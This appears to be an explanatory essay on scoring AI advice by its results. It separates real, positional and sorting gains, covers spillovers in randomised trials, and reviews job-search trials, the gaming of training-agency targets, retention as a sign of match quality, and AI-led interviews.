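# Telling real gains from gains in rank when scoring AI advice by its results

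## What it means for a gain from advice to be absolute or positional

An outcome score rates advice by what later happens to the people who received it. An employment agency uses an outcome score when it judges its counsellors by how many of their clients hold a job six months later, and so does a company that judges an AI system for writing job applications by how many of its users get hired. The same approach can cover advice on which school to apply to or how to ask for a raise. It is appealing because it measures results, and advice can sound sensible and please the person who asked for it without doing that person any good.

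People often want advice about getting something that other people want too. Suppose a school has 30 places and 90 applicants, and ranks them on their applications. An AI adviser helps one girl rewrite her personal statement, and she moves from 31st on the list to 30th. She gets in, and the adviser's score rises. The boy who was 30th drops to 31st and is rejected, but the score doesn't count his loss because he never used the adviser. The same happens when people compete for a single job. Economists call this displacement. IZA World of Labor, a publication of the Institute of Labor Economics, describes the worry that job seekers who get support may benefit at the expense of the people they compete with.

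Plenty of advice helps one person without making anyone else worse off. Teaching someone to mend a bicycle, for example, doesn't harm other cyclists. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes non-rival goods, where one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, from labour markets. The benefit of digital help is fairly clear-cut for non-rival goods, but in labour markets one may have to weigh the benefit to the advised person against harm to others.

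The girl's gain may also be partly real, like the gain in the bicycle example. She may have learned to build an argument while rewriting the statement, or she may suit the school better than the boy would have. Either way, her admission counts as one success in the score, which doesn't separate what she gained from what he lost.

### Positional goods

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the economist Fred Hirsch's 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, which distinguishes the material economy from the positional economy. The material economy consists of output that can keep growing as productivity rises. The positional economy covers goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or that get worse through crowding as more people use them. Hirsch never precisely defined a positional good, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal,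 2025) reconstructs a definition from the book: a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and unless quality falls. Such goods are called "positional" because access to them depends on a person's position in the distribution of something else, such as income for a house by the sea, or qualifications for a desirable job. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." For example, if many people apply for three attractive jobs, the three best-qualified applicants get them, and the same three would get them if every applicant became better qualified by the same amount.

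Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) illustrates the contrast with ice hockey. Any number of fans can watch the Winnipeg Jets on television without spoiling it for one another, but the arena has a limited number of seats.

Hirsch thought that competition for positional goods usually caused a net loss. When more people chase the same leadership jobs, employers screen harder, and applicants spend more years and money on education to reach posts that their predecessors reached with less. Tyssedal stresses that this competition tends to be wasteful, as one of the book's main arguments. This matters for advice because following advice takes time, and if everybody spends an extra ten hours polishing applications, that time doesn't increase the number of jobs.

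Hirsch also described positional competition as a zero-sum game, in which winners gain exactly what losers lose. This seems too strong. Tyssedal points out that the description holds only where supply is absolutely fixed, and in several of Hirsch's own examples it is only nearly fixed. A suburb, for example, can usually take a few more houses and stay pleasant. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have inherently limited supply but thinks Hirsch developed the idea in a needlessly gloomy way. The supply of jobs can also grow, since an employer who meets two strong candidates may find the money to hire both, and new firms open. How often this happens is an empirical question that calling jobs positional doesn't settle.

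The word "positional" is also confusing because it has two definitions. Philosophers mostly follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who define a positional good as one whose value to its owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution of that good. On their definition a master's degree is positional, since it does less to help someone get a job when more people have one. On Hirsch's definition the job is the positional good, and the degree is only a means of getting it. Advice on applications resembles the degree. When scoring advice, it helps to ask whether the gain is positional rather than whether the good is, because one piece of advice, like one degree, can produce absolute and positional gains at once.

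Education is the familiar example of a gain that can be both absolute and positional. Donald Hirsch, Fred's son and a social policy consultant, looked back on the book after twenty-five years in an essay in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. He separated the part of education that gives a limited number of people an edge over others from the part that makes a whole workforce more productive. He thought both were real and that the positional part could keep growing even as the productive part grew.

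### Absolute, positional and sorting gains

An absolute gain is an improvement for the advised person without an offsetting loss to someone else. Examples include learning a skill they go on to use, spending a month less on a job search, and filling a job that would otherwise have stayed vacant.

A positional gain comes from moving ahead of competitors, who lose what the advised person wins. In the school example, if the girl and the boy would have benefited equally from the place and she learned nothing from the rewriting, her whole gain is positional.

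But they might not have benefited equally. In *A Losing Game*, Drissen uses this point to object to describing such contests as zero-sum. She imagines Ana and Ben competing to lead a political party. Leading it is Ana's lifelong dream, while Ben is lukewarm. Only one of them can win, but Ana would gain more from winning than Ben would. Drissen proposes calling such contests "win-lose", which conveys that somebody loses without implying that the gain and loss cancel out.

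A sorting gain is a rise in total value that occurs when different people fill the same places and fit them better. It equals the improvement in one person's match minus the loss in the other's, and it counts as absolute even though one person displaces another. Suppose there are two jobs, bookkeeping and sales, and the value of each match includes what both the worker and the employer get from it. Ana's match is worth 10 in bookkeeping and 5 in sales. Ben's is worth 8 in bookkeeping and 7 in sales. If Ben keeps the books and Ana sells, the total is 13. Now an adviser tells Ana to apply for the bookkeeping job, she gets it instead of Ben, and Ben goes into sales. The total rises to 17. Ana's match has improved by 5 and Ben's has worsened by 1, so 1 of Ana's 5 is positional and the remaining 4 is a sorting gain.

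In the reverse case, Ana starts in bookkeeping and Ben in sales, and an adviser helps Ben take the bookkeeping job from her. Ben gains 1 and Ana loses 5, so the total falls by 4, but the adviser would still have a satisfied client and a better outcome score. We therefore can't tell much from displacement alone about whether the total rose or fell. We also need to know what each person was worth in each job.

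### Losses to rivals and transfers from the other side

Sometimes one person's gain is a loss to someone who is not a competitor. Suppose an AI adviser coaches a man through a salary negotiation for a job he has already won, and he gets £32,000 instead of £30,000. The extra £2,000 is a transfer from the employer, who is on the other side of the market, and no other applicant is worse off. The gain is not absolute, because the employer has lost the same amount, and it is not positional, because the man has not moved ahead of anyone.

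Such transfers belong in a separate category from positional gains because the two change differently as the advice spreads. If every applicant gets help moving up a queue, the moves cancel out and the group is no better off. But applicants can all end up with more money if they all get help negotiating, at least until employers respond by making lower first offers or hiring fewer people. Counting jobs or pay can't settle whether that is a good result, because it depends on who ought to have the money.

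Transfers are also easy to miss in the data. In a study that records only workers' pay, the £2,000 will look like a gain with no offsetting loss, even when everyone takes the advice, because the employers who lost the money are not in the sample. Detecting the transfer requires measuring the employers too. But if the employer has a fixed pay budget for the year, the man's £2,000 comes out of his colleagues' raises, and his gain is positional.

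Whether a gain looks absolute or positional can also depend on which countries are counted. Donald Hirsch noted that a better-educated workforce might help a country mainly by winning high-value business from countries with less educated workforces. That gain would look absolute in national statistics but partly positional in worldwide totals.

### Notation for outcomes that depend on other people

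To separate these gains in data, we need notation that shows how a person's result depends on other people's advice as well as their own. Let Y(d, s) be the average outcome for people in a given situation, where each person's outcome is, for instance, 1 if they find a job and 0 if they do not. Here d is 1 if those people receive the advice and 0 if they do not, and s is saturation, the share of people in the market who receive it, from 0 to 1. For example, Y(1, 0.5) = 0.6 means that 60 per cent of advised people find jobs when half the market has advice.

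The direct effect compares advised and unadvised people in the same market at the same saturation:

Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

A spillover is the effect of some people's advice on the outcomes of others. Since those others may or may not have advice themselves, there are two to write down:

- on unadvised people: Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)
- on advised people: Y(1, s) − Y(1, 0)

Y(1, 0) stands for a single advised person among so many unadvised people that the advised share is practically zero, so the 1 and the 0 don't contradict each other.

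The full-uptake effect compares a market where everyone has the advice with one where nobody does:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

A government would want to know the total effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), before giving an AI adviser to every job seeker in the country. This equals the benefit to a lone advised person, Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), plus the spillover on advised people as saturation rises from zero to one, Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0). A pilot with a handful of users can estimate the first term but not the second.

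At intermediate saturations, the market-level effect is the average outcome of everybody, advised or not, minus Y(0, 0). This equals s times the direct effect, plus the spillover on unadvised people. When that spillover is negative, multiplying the direct effect by the number of people advised overstates the total effect.

An ordinary randomised trial gives advice to people chosen by lot, compares them with those not chosen, and treats the difference in outcomes as the effect of the advice. This assumes no interference, which means that one person's treatment does not change another person's outcome. (Statisticians usually state this as one half of the "stable unit treatment value assumption".) If the assumption holds, s can be dropped from the notation, both spillovers are zero, and the direct effect equals the full-uptake effect. The assumption fails where people compete for places. Randomisation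 makes the two groups alike at the start, but it cannot stop the advised group from taking jobs that the comparison group would have had.

Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out the standard approach to the problem in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (2008). Without any restriction the problem is intractable, because each person's outcome might depend on exactly which other people received treatment, and there are around 10²⁹ ways to pick 50 people out of 100. Hudgens and Halloran assume that people fall into separate groups, with interference only inside groups, and they average over the possible selections within each group. They randomise twice, first assigning groups to different levels of treatment and then choosing who gets it inside each group. Writing Y(d, s) simplifies further by assuming that the share of people advised matters, but not which people they are.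 That can mislead, because ten advised accountants are more of a threat to an eleventh accountant than ten advised nurses are.

Much of this work grew out of research on vaccines, where interference is obvious. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* defines the direct effect by comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people in one population, and the indirect effect by comparing the unvaccinated people in that population with people in a population that has no vaccine. The same definitions apply to advice, but the indirect effect is often harmful instead of protective. My neighbour's vaccination tends to protect me, whereas advice that improves my neighbour's job application tends to lower my chances if we want the same job.

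### Two towns with the same direct effect

Two imaginary towns have 100 job seekers each. Without advice, 40 people in each town would find jobs. An agency advises half the seekers in each town, chosen at random. In Town A, 25 of the advised people and 15 of the unadvised find jobs. In Town B, 27 of the advised and 17 of the unadvised do.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs found if nobody has advice | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
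| Jobs found by advised people | 25 of 50 (50%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Jobs found by unadvised people | 15 of 50 (30%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Direct effect | 20 points | 20 points |
| Spillover on unadvised people | −10 points | −6 points |
| Jobs found in total | 40 | 44 |
| Market-level effect | 0 points | +4 points |

A trial in either town would show the same increase of 20 percentage points in the chance of finding work. With 50 people advised, the agency would appear to have created ten jobs in each town, but it created none in Town A and four in Town B.

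Without advice, 20 people in each half of each town would have found work. With advice, the advised half of Town A gains five jobs and the unadvised half loses five, so the town gains none overall. In Town B, the advised half gains seven and the unadvised half loses three. Half of Town A's direct effect is therefore a decline in the comparison group, which would be counted as a further benefit of the advice in a trial inside the town.

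A trial inside Town A could not show this, because half the town has the advice. The agency would also need to know that 40 per cent of people would have found work if nobody had it. It would have to get that figure from similar towns where it gave no advice, and the towns must not affect one another. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) gives the example of an urban renewal programme in one town that may draw capital away from others, which leaves its overall effect ambiguous. If Town B's four extra jobs are across the municipal border, and people there would otherwise have had them, the region has gained no jobs.

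The figures for half uptake also don't determine the figures for full uptake. In Town A, if there are 40 jobs regardless of what anyone does, advising everybody leaves 40 people in work, so the full-uptake effect is zero. Town B's four extra jobs might become eight when the other half of the town gets the advice, or stay at four if only four vacancies would have gone unfilled. They might also shrink if the advice sends everyone after the same openings. Spillovers fell on unadvised job seekers in a French experiment by Crépon and colleagues (2013), but in Denmark Altmann and colleagues found them among other advised seekers instead.

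Town A's zero counts only the change in the number of jobs. If the advice led people to posts that suit them better, the same 40 jobs may now be worth more to the people in them and to their employers, which would be a sorting gain that isn't shown in the table. The town may equally have lost from the advice. If each of the 50 advised people put ten more hours into applications, the town spent 500 more hours on deciding who gets the same 40 jobs.

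## Scoring advice by what happens to the person who takes it

An agency in either of the two towns could defend its score by saying its job is to help the people who come to it. Advice on applications seems similar to legal advice, where clients expect their lawyer to work for them and not for the other side. The girl who wants help with her personal statement hasn't asked the adviser to weigh her interests against those of the boy ranked just above her. She would have reason to feel betrayed if the adviser withheld its best suggestions because the boy deserved the place more. Deciding who deserves the place is the school's job. On this view, an adviser should help its users as much as it can, and a good score measures how much better off they are.

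Scoring advice by what happens to the person who takes it is also practical. An employment agency usually knows which of its clients have found work, and a company with an AI adviser can ask its users. It is much harder to find out what happened to everyone they competed with, because nobody has a list of those people. An agency can also choose at random who gets the advice, which gives it a fair test at little cost.

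The loyalty argument is strongest when the user chooses the adviser. It is weaker for a ministry deciding which adviser to fund, because the ministry also has duties to the boy. The comparison with lawyers also depends on both sides having a lawyer and on the judge deciding better after hearing both. A school that reads 90 polished statements may not decide better than it did before.

### Success rates, comparisons and trials

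The simplest score is a raw success rate, such as the share of users who find a job within six months. This rate depends heavily on who the users are. An adviser for newly qualified nurses will have a higher rate than one for people who have been out of work for five years, even if the nurses ignore its advice. The rate also rises when the economy improves.

Comparing users of an AI adviser with non-users controls for the economy, since both groups face the same one, but people choose whether to use an adviser, so the groups may differ in other ways. In *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer*, the online job marketplace ZipRecruiter reports its own survey of job seekers from the first quarter of 2026. Among frequent users of AI in job search, 76 per cent had received at least one offer, against 33 per cent of those who avoided AI. ZipRecruiter cautions that people with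 more resources, connections and confidence may be the ones who take up AI, and that a causal link remains unproven, so the figures don't establish that AI doubles a person's chances.

The survey's figures on education show how such a gap could arise. Some 92 per cent of job seekers with graduate degrees used AI in their search, compared with 60 per cent of high school graduates. Take 100 people from each group and suppose, using made-up numbers, that 70 of those with graduate degrees and 40 of the high school graduates get an offer whether or not they use AI. Then 58 per cent of the AI users have an offer and 45 per cent of the non-users do, a gap of 13 points even though AI had no effect. The gap in the survey was 43 points, so education probably doesn't explain all of it. Other differences would add to the gap. For example, someone who has sent 200 applications has had more use for AI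 than someone who has sent five, and also more chances of an offer.

A randomised comparison removes this problem, because the confident and the well connected end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers.

### Two trials of automated job advice

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, ran a trial in Edinburgh with 295 job seekers, who came to a university computer room once a week for up to twelve weeks to look for real vacancies. For the first three weeks, everybody used an ordinary search page. From the fourth week, about half could use a page where they entered a preferred occupation and saw a list of others that people often move into from it or that need similar skills. The software drew on British and Danish employment data and an American database of skills. It cost £20,000 to design and almost nothing for each extra user. The researchers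 chose which weekly sessions got the new page partly by chance and partly by alternating between time slots.

The advised group got 44 per cent more interviews. The increase was significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance would produce a difference this large up to one time in ten if the advice did nothing. The gains went mainly to people who had been searching in a narrow range of occupations and had been out of work for more than 80 days.

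More interviews did not lead to more jobs, at least within the twelve weeks. By the end, 22 per cent of the advised group had found work, against 28 per cent of the unadvised. Belot and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because about 15 per cent of participants had dropped out with an unclear outcome and the trial was far too small to test job finding. They calculate that detecting a 44 per cent rise in job finding would take about 3,800 observations in each group, and they had at most eight for each person. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about scoring advice by interviews. People may do worse at interviews for occupations that are new to them, in which case the extra interviews would lead to a job less often than usual.

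Their second trial measured jobs directly. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026), in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, report that the advice increased stable employment and earnings, with larger effects for people who had been out of work longer. The working-paper version, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2022), gives detailed figures. The researchers worked with a company that the British government pays to help disabled and long-term unemployed people into work. The trial included 1,394 people in Greater Manchester who registered on the company's job search site, which randomly chose about 60 per cent of them to receive suggestions.

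These people had much weaker prospects than the job seekers in Edinburgh. They had been out of work for more than five years on average, more than half had a disability, and about one in ten had never had a job. When an advised person chose an occupation to search for, the site suggested up to ten more. It also listed 18 occupations that require no qualifications, for people who didn't know where to start.

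About 800 participants searched on the site at least once. Among them, 16 per cent of those without advice had found a job lasting at least six months by the tenth month, and the share was roughly 3 to 5 percentage points higher among those with advice. After nine months, 8 per cent of those without advice had reached total earnings of £3,415, the equivalent of six months at 16 hours a week on the minimum wage, and the share with advice was 3 points higher. Both results were significant only at the 10 per cent level. People who had been out of work for more than 18 months gained more, with the share in stable jobs 7 points higher after nine months, while those with shorter spells did not appear to benefit.

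The differences shrank and were no longer statistically significant when Belot and colleagues included the roughly 600 people who registered but never searched. Leaving these people out is reasonable because they never saw a suggestion. The two versions of the site also looked the same until someone began to search, so the advice couldn't have influenced who searched.

The £3,415 threshold matched one of the measures used to judge the company, which was paid partly by results. In the trial, 8 per cent of unadvised people and 11 per cent of advised people reached the threshold, so about eight of every 11 advised people who reached it would have done so without the suggestions. Judging the suggestions by the raw success rate would credit them with all 11, rather than the three implied by the trial.

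### Moving jobs to people who have waited longest

Belot and colleagues could not tell whether the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other people. They expect large gains even if each job won by a long-term unemployed person means one fewer for someone who lost their job recently. Recently unemployed people find work much faster, so the person who missed out would spend less time on benefits than the long-term unemployed person would have.

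It isn't clear that this reduces unemployment overall. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, and any waiting the long-term unemployed person avoids falls on other job seekers. Suppose that person would otherwise have waited another 50 months for a job, and the person they displace waits an extra ten. The other 40 months then fall on other job seekers, starting with whoever might have got the displaced person's next job.

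Spreading the months of unemployment across more people may still be better. Five people who each wait ten months for a job probably suffer less than one person who waits 50, since a long spell out of work can wear away skills and confidence and put employers off. When advice helps someone who has been unemployed for a long time, the gain is still positional, but it goes to someone near the back of the queue, and many people would think that fair even if the advice creates no jobs.

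This defence only works if the advice reaches people with poor job prospects. The Manchester trial was for such people, but in ZipRecruiter's survey the most educated job seekers were the most likely to use AI. If an AI adviser with users like these moves jobs from some people to others, those jobs may well go to people who already had better chances.

### Advice on health, careers and relationships

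People don't have to compete to feel better. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice from a chatbot improves well-being. The researchers, most of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Each person picked health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned people to discuss that topic with a chatbot that gave advice or to talk about their hobbies instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of them answered questions about what they had done and how they felt.

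In the advice groups, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group about hobbies, and 59.5 per cent of that group said they had followed them. When the chatbot had personal information about the user, the figure in the advice groups rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People were somewhat less likely to act on career advice than on health advice (65 against 73 per cent).

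Following the advice so readily did not leave participants better off. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and life satisfaction into a single well-being score. The advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobby group immediately after the conversation, and the groups did not detectably differ at the follow-up. Depression or anxiety symptoms worsened markedly in about 6 to 8 per cent of people, with similar rates in every group.

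Without the hobby group, it would have been easy to reach the opposite conclusion, because people who followed personal advice improved more than those who didn't and were more likely to say it had made them feel better. The same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better afterwards, whatever the suggestion is. The trial assigned the advice at random, but each person chose whether to follow it, so comparing followers with non-followers has the same problem as ZipRecruiter's survey.

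The trial has limits as a test of AI advice in general. It covered one short conversation with a model that is now more than two years old, and the researchers had to rely on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice. The hobby group also talked to a chatbot, so the result compares advice with a different conversation rather than with no conversation.

Rivalry, though, is much less of a worry here than with job offers, because one person can sleep better after taking advice without anyone else sleeping worse. The participants also came from all over the UK, so they are unlikely to have affected one another, and we can compare the groups with little concern that one gained at the other's expense.

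One person's gain in well-being can still come at another's expense, however. Career advice that wins someone a promotion may make them happier and a colleague unhappier. People also judge their lives partly by how others are doing, so a neighbour's success can leave them less satisfied with their own lives. A researcher who asks only the person who took the advice how they feel will miss both kinds of loss.

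### Paying training agencies by results

For decades, the United States has scored training agencies by what happens to their clients. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the federal government funded some 600 local agencies to train poor and laid-off workers. Agencies could receive bonuses for meeting targets on how many trainees found work and how much they earned. Far more people were eligible than the agencies could serve, so staff had a good deal of choice over whom to enrol.

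Judging a job-training agency by its placement rate rewards it for enrolling people who would find work anyway, a practice known as cream skimming. Suppose an agency can fill its places with either recently laid-off bookkeepers or people who left school early. Training would raise the share who find work from 70 to 72 per cent among the bookkeepers, and from 20 to 35 per cent among the early school leavers. The agency would have a placement rate of 72 per cent if it took the bookkeepers and only 35 per cent if it took the early school leavers, even though training raises the school leavers' chances by 15 points and the bookkeepers' by 2.

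Agencies also had some control over when a result counted, because a trainee was included in the figures only when the agency formally ended their enrolment. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) that agencies timed these endings to win bonuses, and that this made the training less effective.

In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 agencies either to a group that could enter the programme or to one that could not. In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith used the results to check the official scores against the programme's real effects. They found that the short-term measures behind the bonuses were only weakly related to the long-term effects on employment and earnings, and that the relationship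 was sometimes negative.

Cream skimming does not seem to be the main explanation. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith estimated that it had little effect on the programme's overall benefit. In the 1990s, Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber found that staff at a training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, did the reverse, preferring less employable applicants despite the incentives. The deeper problem is that a placement rate doesn't measure what training adds, even when nobody manipulates it.

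Later laws changed the measures. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 measured whether people were still in work six months later and how their earnings had changed. Staying in work may also indicate how well the job suited them. Staff were still tempted to choose easy cases. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported that the measures were making some local staff reluctant to serve people who were less likely to find and keep a job.

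The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 measures employment in the second and fourth quarters after people leave a programme, along with their median earnings in the second quarter and the credentials and skills they gain. It also requires the government to adjust targets for the kinds of people each programme serves and for the local economy. This makes cream skimming less rewarding, but only to the extent that official records identify the easy cases. A caseworker who meets two applicants with the same age, schooling and work history can often tell if one is much more motivated.

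A company that markets an AI adviser on its success rate faces similar temptations. It could advertise to people who were likely to succeed anyway, or design the software to steer users toward jobs that are easy to get. A randomised trial would remove much of the reward for this, because the unadvised group would contain the same kinds of people and would do nearly as well. But the company would still get full credit for moving its users ahead of other applicants.

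### What a perfect trial cannot measure

Suppose researchers avoided all the faults above by assigning the advice at random, keeping every participant in the trial, and checking every job against tax records. The participants would still be competing with people outside the trial.

When Belot and colleagues ran their first trial, about 9,000 people in Edinburgh were claiming jobseeker's allowance. In a hypothetical trial in a city with that many job seekers, 100 people get advice and 100 don't, and 45 of the advised group find jobs, compared with 40 of the comparison group. If the five extra jobs would otherwise have stayed vacant, the city has gained five jobs. If they would have gone to other job seekers, the city has gained none, but the five losses are spread over 8,900 people. The comparison group would lose only about 0.06 of a job in total, which is too little to detect. The trial's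 results would therefore look the same whether the displacement rate was zero or one.

Expanding the trial to the whole city wouldn't solve this, because many of the losses would then fall on the comparison group, as in Town A. Belot and colleagues also point out that firms might create more jobs in response to more efficient searching, a benefit of wider use that a small trial would miss.

The trial wouldn't show whether the advice had produced a sorting gain either, because it doesn't record who missed out. Without that information, we also can't test the fairness argument for helping the long-term unemployed, which depends on the people who missed out having better prospects than the people who got the jobs.

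## Scoring advice by how well and how long the match lasts

The people who missed out on a job are hard to trace, but an agency can usually find out how the job went for the person who got it. If advice only moved that person ahead of other applicants, the match should be no better than the one it replaced. If the advice made a weak candidate look strong, the match should be worse. But if the adviser pointed someone towards work that suits them, that person should do the job better, and probably keep it longer, than whoever would otherwise have had it. A score based on how the job goes after the offer might therefore detect sorting gains, which a count of offers can't. It would also stop rewarding advisers for coaching people into jobs they soon leave, which is one reason some official targets are based on whether people are still in work months later.

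Researchers mostly judge a match by how long it lasts, what it pays, how the employer rates the worker, or how much the worker produces. Each measure partly reflects fit but also changes for reasons unrelated to it.

### Why poor matches end

The argument for treating a long stay as a sign of fit comes from Jovanovic's *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover* (1979). In his model, a worker is more productive in some jobs than in others, and nobody knows beforehand how a particular pairing will turn out. The worker and employer estimate the worker's productivity more precisely over time, since a good year is less likely to be luck than a good month. The employer pays according to the current estimate, and the worker leaves once it has fallen so far that starting again elsewhere looks better.

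In a simplified version with made-up numbers, new workers produce 10 units a month on average. After n months, the best estimate of a worker's future monthly output gives a weight of n/(n + 4) to that worker's own average and the remaining weight to the general average of 10. The 4 reflects how much luck affects a month's output, compared with the real differences between matches. For a worker who averages 7, the estimate is 9.4 after one month, 8.5 after four months and 7.75 after a year. If the cost of changing jobs makes it worthwhile only when the estimate drops below 8.6, this worker leaves after the fourth month. In Jovanovic's full model the threshold rises over time, because there is less left to learn and so less chance that a disappointing job will turn out well.

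Poor matches therefore tend to end early and good ones tend to continue. This explains why people who have been in a job for years rarely leave it, and it makes retention informative about how people were hired. Suppose an employer hires 100 people, 50 of whom suit the work. All the unsuitable ones leave within six months, and the other 50 stay. If better advice to applicants means that 60 of the next 100 suit the work, 60 will stay, so retention in this example counts the good matches exactly.

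### Staying for other reasons

Retention is a less reliable guide when other jobs are scarce. If half of the 50 unsuitable workers can't find another job, 75 of the 100 will still be there after six months, although nobody's match has improved. A worse labour market would therefore raise the score of an adviser judged on retention.

Contracts and visa rules can have the same effect. Some employers make workers repay the cost of their training if they leave within a year, and some migrants can't change employers without losing their visas. But a good match may end early because the worker gets an even better offer or the job was only meant to last three months.

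People also differ in how readily they change jobs. Mincer and Jovanovic (1979), in *Labor Mobility and Wages*, connect these differences partly to skills that are worth more at one firm than at others. Someone who has spent two years learning an employer's unusual computer system has a reason to stay, even if a different job would have suited them better at the start. Other people would stay a long time almost anywhere. An employer who gets better at spotting such people will keep more of its hires, but rival employers will be left with more of the applicants who tend to move on. Some of the gain in retention would then be positional, with employers as the competitors.

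### Job tests and length of stay

The largest studies of retention in this area concern how employers select people, not advice to applicants. They still help show how much can be learned from retention.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test asked about computer skills, personality and how the applicant would handle situations at work, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red rating. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred. The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare nearly 266,000 people hired with and without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the same time could have affected the results.

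Among people who had left these jobs by the time the data ended, the median stay was 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that people hired with the test stayed just over 25 per cent longer, or about 14 per cent longer counting only those who had already left. The share who stayed at least six months rose by 6 percentage points, and the share who stayed at least a year by 7.5 points. The researchers adjusted for unemployment rates, since people can also stay longer when other jobs are scarce.

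Hoffman and colleagues also had data on output per hour, such as the number of calls someone handles, for about a quarter of the workers. Green, yellow and red hires produced about the same amount per hour, though those with better ratings stayed longer.

A longer stay can still be valuable, because new workers in these firms spend their first weeks in paid training. If training takes four weeks and someone stays for 14, the employer gets ten weeks of work for 14 weeks of pay. If they stay 25 per cent longer, it gets 13.5 weeks of work for 17.5 weeks of pay, and the productive share of paid time rises from 71 to 77 per cent. This is a real saving if people stay because the work suits them. If the test only picks out people who would have stayed that long anywhere, other employers will have to train more replacements.

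Output per hour is closer to what an employer wants than length of stay, but it is hard to count in jobs where people work in teams or do many different things, though easy in call centres. It also doesn't show whether the job suits the worker. Two clerks might enter the same number of records each hour while one enjoys the work and the other dreads it. Length of stay can reflect that difference, provided the unhappy clerk is able to leave.

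All these measures cover only people who got hired. A manager who hires a red-rated applicant has probably seen something promising that the test missed, so red hires are likely to be better than the average red applicant. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the ratings would therefore predict larger differences in length of stay among all applicants than they do among hires.

The managers' own judgement did not seem to help much. Those who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for the applicants each manager had to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. This is a reason to worry about interview coaching, which works by improving a manager's impression of the applicant.

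### AI-led interviews

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report a randomised trial with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they assigned about 40,000 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the remaining applicants choose between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and the results of a standard test, then decided whom to hire.

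Applicants got an offer 8.70 per cent of the time with a human interviewer and 9.73 per cent of the time with the AI interviewer, an increase of 12 per cent. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to stay in the job at least a month.

The last figure counts everyone who applied, and more people in the AI group had a job to stay in, so it does not show that people stayed longer. Applicants in the two groups accepted offers at similar rates, and those who accepted were 6 per cent more likely to start if the AI had interviewed them. Multiplying 1.12 by 1.06 gives 1.19, which accounts for nearly all the extra starts. The number who lasted a month rose by about the same proportion as the number who started, so those who started were about equally likely to last a month in both groups.

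Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* quotes Jabarian as saying that AI interviews bring out information that "predicts real match quality". The article also says that people who started work after an AI interview were 6 per cent more likely to last a month. However, Jabarian and Henkel calculated that figure for everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started. The data better support a more modest reading, that the company found more people about as good as its usual hires.

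That is still useful, and the offers alone wouldn't have shown it. Recruiters knew which applicants the AI had interviewed and gave them higher scores, so the extra offers could have come from leniency. If so, the extra hires would probably have been weaker and more likely to drop out. The later version of the study, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Notes to a podcast about the study, *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, report no significant difference in how many people the employers dismissed.

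One month is a short time to judge a match, especially when people spend part of it in training. A review of AI recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), also cautions that the results may not apply elsewhere, because they come from one recruitment provider, one labour market and one kind of job.

It's unclear whether the extra hires displaced anyone. The recruiters judged each applicant against a standard rather than filling a fixed number of places, so an offer to one applicant didn't necessarily take an offer from another. But applicants in this industry often apply to several recruitment companies at once, so some of the extra people who started work may otherwise have been hired by a rival company.

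We can't assume that advice to applicants has similar effects. Employers use job tests and interviews to find out which applicants will do well, while an applicant's adviser works for someone who may want the job whether or not it suits them. Better interviewing and better coaching could easily have opposite effects on how long people stay.

### Pay, ratings and résumé help

Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, tested help for applicants on an online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as design, writing and software. Among 480,948 people who began to register in June and July 2021, a random half got an advanced grammar checker. It underlined mistakes in their profile, which serves as a résumé, and suggested corrections, but did not write the text for them.

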